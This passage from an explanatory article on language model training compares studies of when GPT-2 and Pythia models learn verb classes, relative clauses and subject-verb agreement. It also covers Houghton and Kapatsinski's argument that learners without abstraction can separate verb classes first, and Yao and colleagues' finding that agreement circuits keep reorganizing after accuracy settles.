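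The other test compared relative clauses, as in "The person that they sold the land to", with similar sentences without one, such as "The person thinks that they sold the land to". GPT-2 learned this difference at a median of 950 steps for reciprocal verbs and 1,900 for giving verbs. A fully abstract rule for relative clauses should apply to both verb classes as soon as the model learns it, so GPT-2 must have first learned something narrower. The classes also take different prepositions, which could explain some of the delay.

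### Why the two results are compatible

Michaelov and Arnett measured which form of a verb a model predicts after a noun, while Jian and Manning measured which nouns it predicts after a verb. Jian and Manning's method can't detect Michaelov and Arnett's first stage, in which a model predicts every word from its overall frequency. Such a model makes the same predictions after "gave" as after "goes", so all the distances between verbs are zero until it begins to use the context. Both studies are therefore consistent with a model that first learns which words are common, then how broad groups of contexts differ, and finally how individual verbs differ.

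Michaelov and colleagues report that Stanford's published GPT-2 runs also progressed from single-word to five-word statistics. The class differences that Jian and Manning observed therefore arose in a type of model that starts from word frequencies.

The step numbers in these studies are not directly comparable, because a step covers very different amounts of text:

| Models | Tokens per step | Tokens after 1,000 steps |
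|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, trained by Chang and colleagues | 33,000 | 33 million |
| GPT-2, published by Stanford | 0.5 million | 0.5 billion |
| Pythia | 2.1 million | 2.1 billion |

Michaelov and colleagues report about half a million tokens per step for the Stanford models. Jian and Manning give a batch size of 32 for the same models, which would mean far fewer tokens per step, but 32 may be the share of the batch that each processor handled.

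By that count, the verb classes were clearly separate at step 300, after about 160 million tokens. The Pythia models began to follow the preceding noun after roughly 270 million to 1.1 billion tokens. But this doesn't show that models learn verb classes before agreement, because token counts aren't a reliable way to compare progress across models either. Michaelov and colleagues found that the models with smaller batches generally reached each phase in fewer steps than Pythia, even though each step covered only a quarter as much text. Researchers would need to run both tests on the same checkpoints to establish the order.

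### Abstraction or shared statistics

Even if classes separate first, the model may not have learned a class. "Give" and "sell" occur with many of the same words, so a learner that kept a separate record for each verb would still end up with similar records. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, a reply to Jian and Manning, Houghton and Kapatsinski argue that such a learner can also separate classes first.

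One reason is that the test for classes only requires distances between classes to be larger than distances within them, whereas the test for individual verbs requires distances to reach a certain size, which Houghton and Kapatsinski set at 0.01. Suppose that early in training the average distance is 0.002 within classes and 0.004 between them. The classes can already pass their test, but the differences between individual verbs are too small to count. If every distance then grows fivefold, the averages rise to 0.01 and 0.02, and the individual differences count too. The classes seem to have been learned first, even though the distances within and between them grew at the same rate.

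To test this, Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated learners that had no classes and shared no information between verbs. One moved smoothly from treating all words as equally likely to knowing each verb's true probabilities. Classes separated first in 85% of its runs. The other learned from individual observations, using the formula

P(word | verb) = (count + k) / (n + k · V)

Here count is how often the word has occurred with the verb, n is the number of words observed with that verb, and V is the vocabulary size, which was 1,000. Adding the constant k has the same effect as if the learner had already seen every word k times with the verb, so a larger k makes the learner less sensitive to each real observation. If a word has occurred once in ten observations, its probability is 9% when k is 0.001 and 0.2% when k is 1.

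| k | Classes separated first | Individual verbs separated first | Same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 0% | 98–99% | Under 1% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 17% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 10% |

In the remaining runs, at least one of the two changes never appeared. The order therefore depended on how strongly single observations affected the learner, even though it never formed abstractions. Jian and Manning's word-counting program used a single value of k, 0.5, with a much larger vocabulary. The program may have differed from GPT-2 because it was more sensitive to individual examples.

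This is a strong objection to inferring abstraction from the order of learning, but it does not show that GPT-2 stores information about each verb separately. Other experiments suggest that trained models share information between words. For example, Studdiford and Misra's new nouns took on the behavior of existing singular or plural nouns. Leong and Linzen's models accepted the passive of "cost" more readily after "cost" had appeared in the contexts of "drop". It is unknown whether GPT-2 was already sharing information this way at step 300.

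Controlled retraining could show whether a model uses what it learns about one verb to predict another, a part of abstraction that the order of learning cannot reveal. Researchers could change the sentences with "sell" so that places follow it instead of recipients, leave the sentences with "give" alone, and see whether the model's early predictions for "give" change. A change would mean that the model applies what it learned about "sell" to "give", since a model that learned each verb separately would make the same predictions as before.

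Houghton and Kapatsinski doubt that learning about a verb can be clearly separated from learning about its class, because the two partly overlap. For example, "give" is distinctive partly because recipients follow it, but it shares this trait with "sell". They also cite evidence that transformers combine how a word itself is used with the average for its class, in proportions that depend on the word's frequency. If so, a common verb like "give" should diverge from its class average early, while a rare one like "bequeath" should behave like a typical member of its class for longer. Jian and Manning's data could show this, but they did not compare common and rare verbs.

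The way a model handles a pattern can also change after its behavior has settled. Yao and colleagues traced the circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia models. At training steps 256 and 512, the 410-million-parameter models still chose the singular verb regardless of the subject. By step 2,000, the median model chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject in 96.9% of pairs. Accuracy changed little after that, but the circuit continued to reorganize. In the one-billion-parameter model, two attention heads carried the subject's number early in training and a different head carried it later, and the circuit ended up with fewer neurons.

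Yao and colleagues compare this to cases in which a network first memorizes its training examples and later replaces them with a smaller, more general solution. The comparison is suggestive, but a smaller circuit is not necessarily more general. The final models were slightly less accurate than they had been at step 2,000, and all of the one-billion-parameter model's remaining errors were in sentences with attractors.
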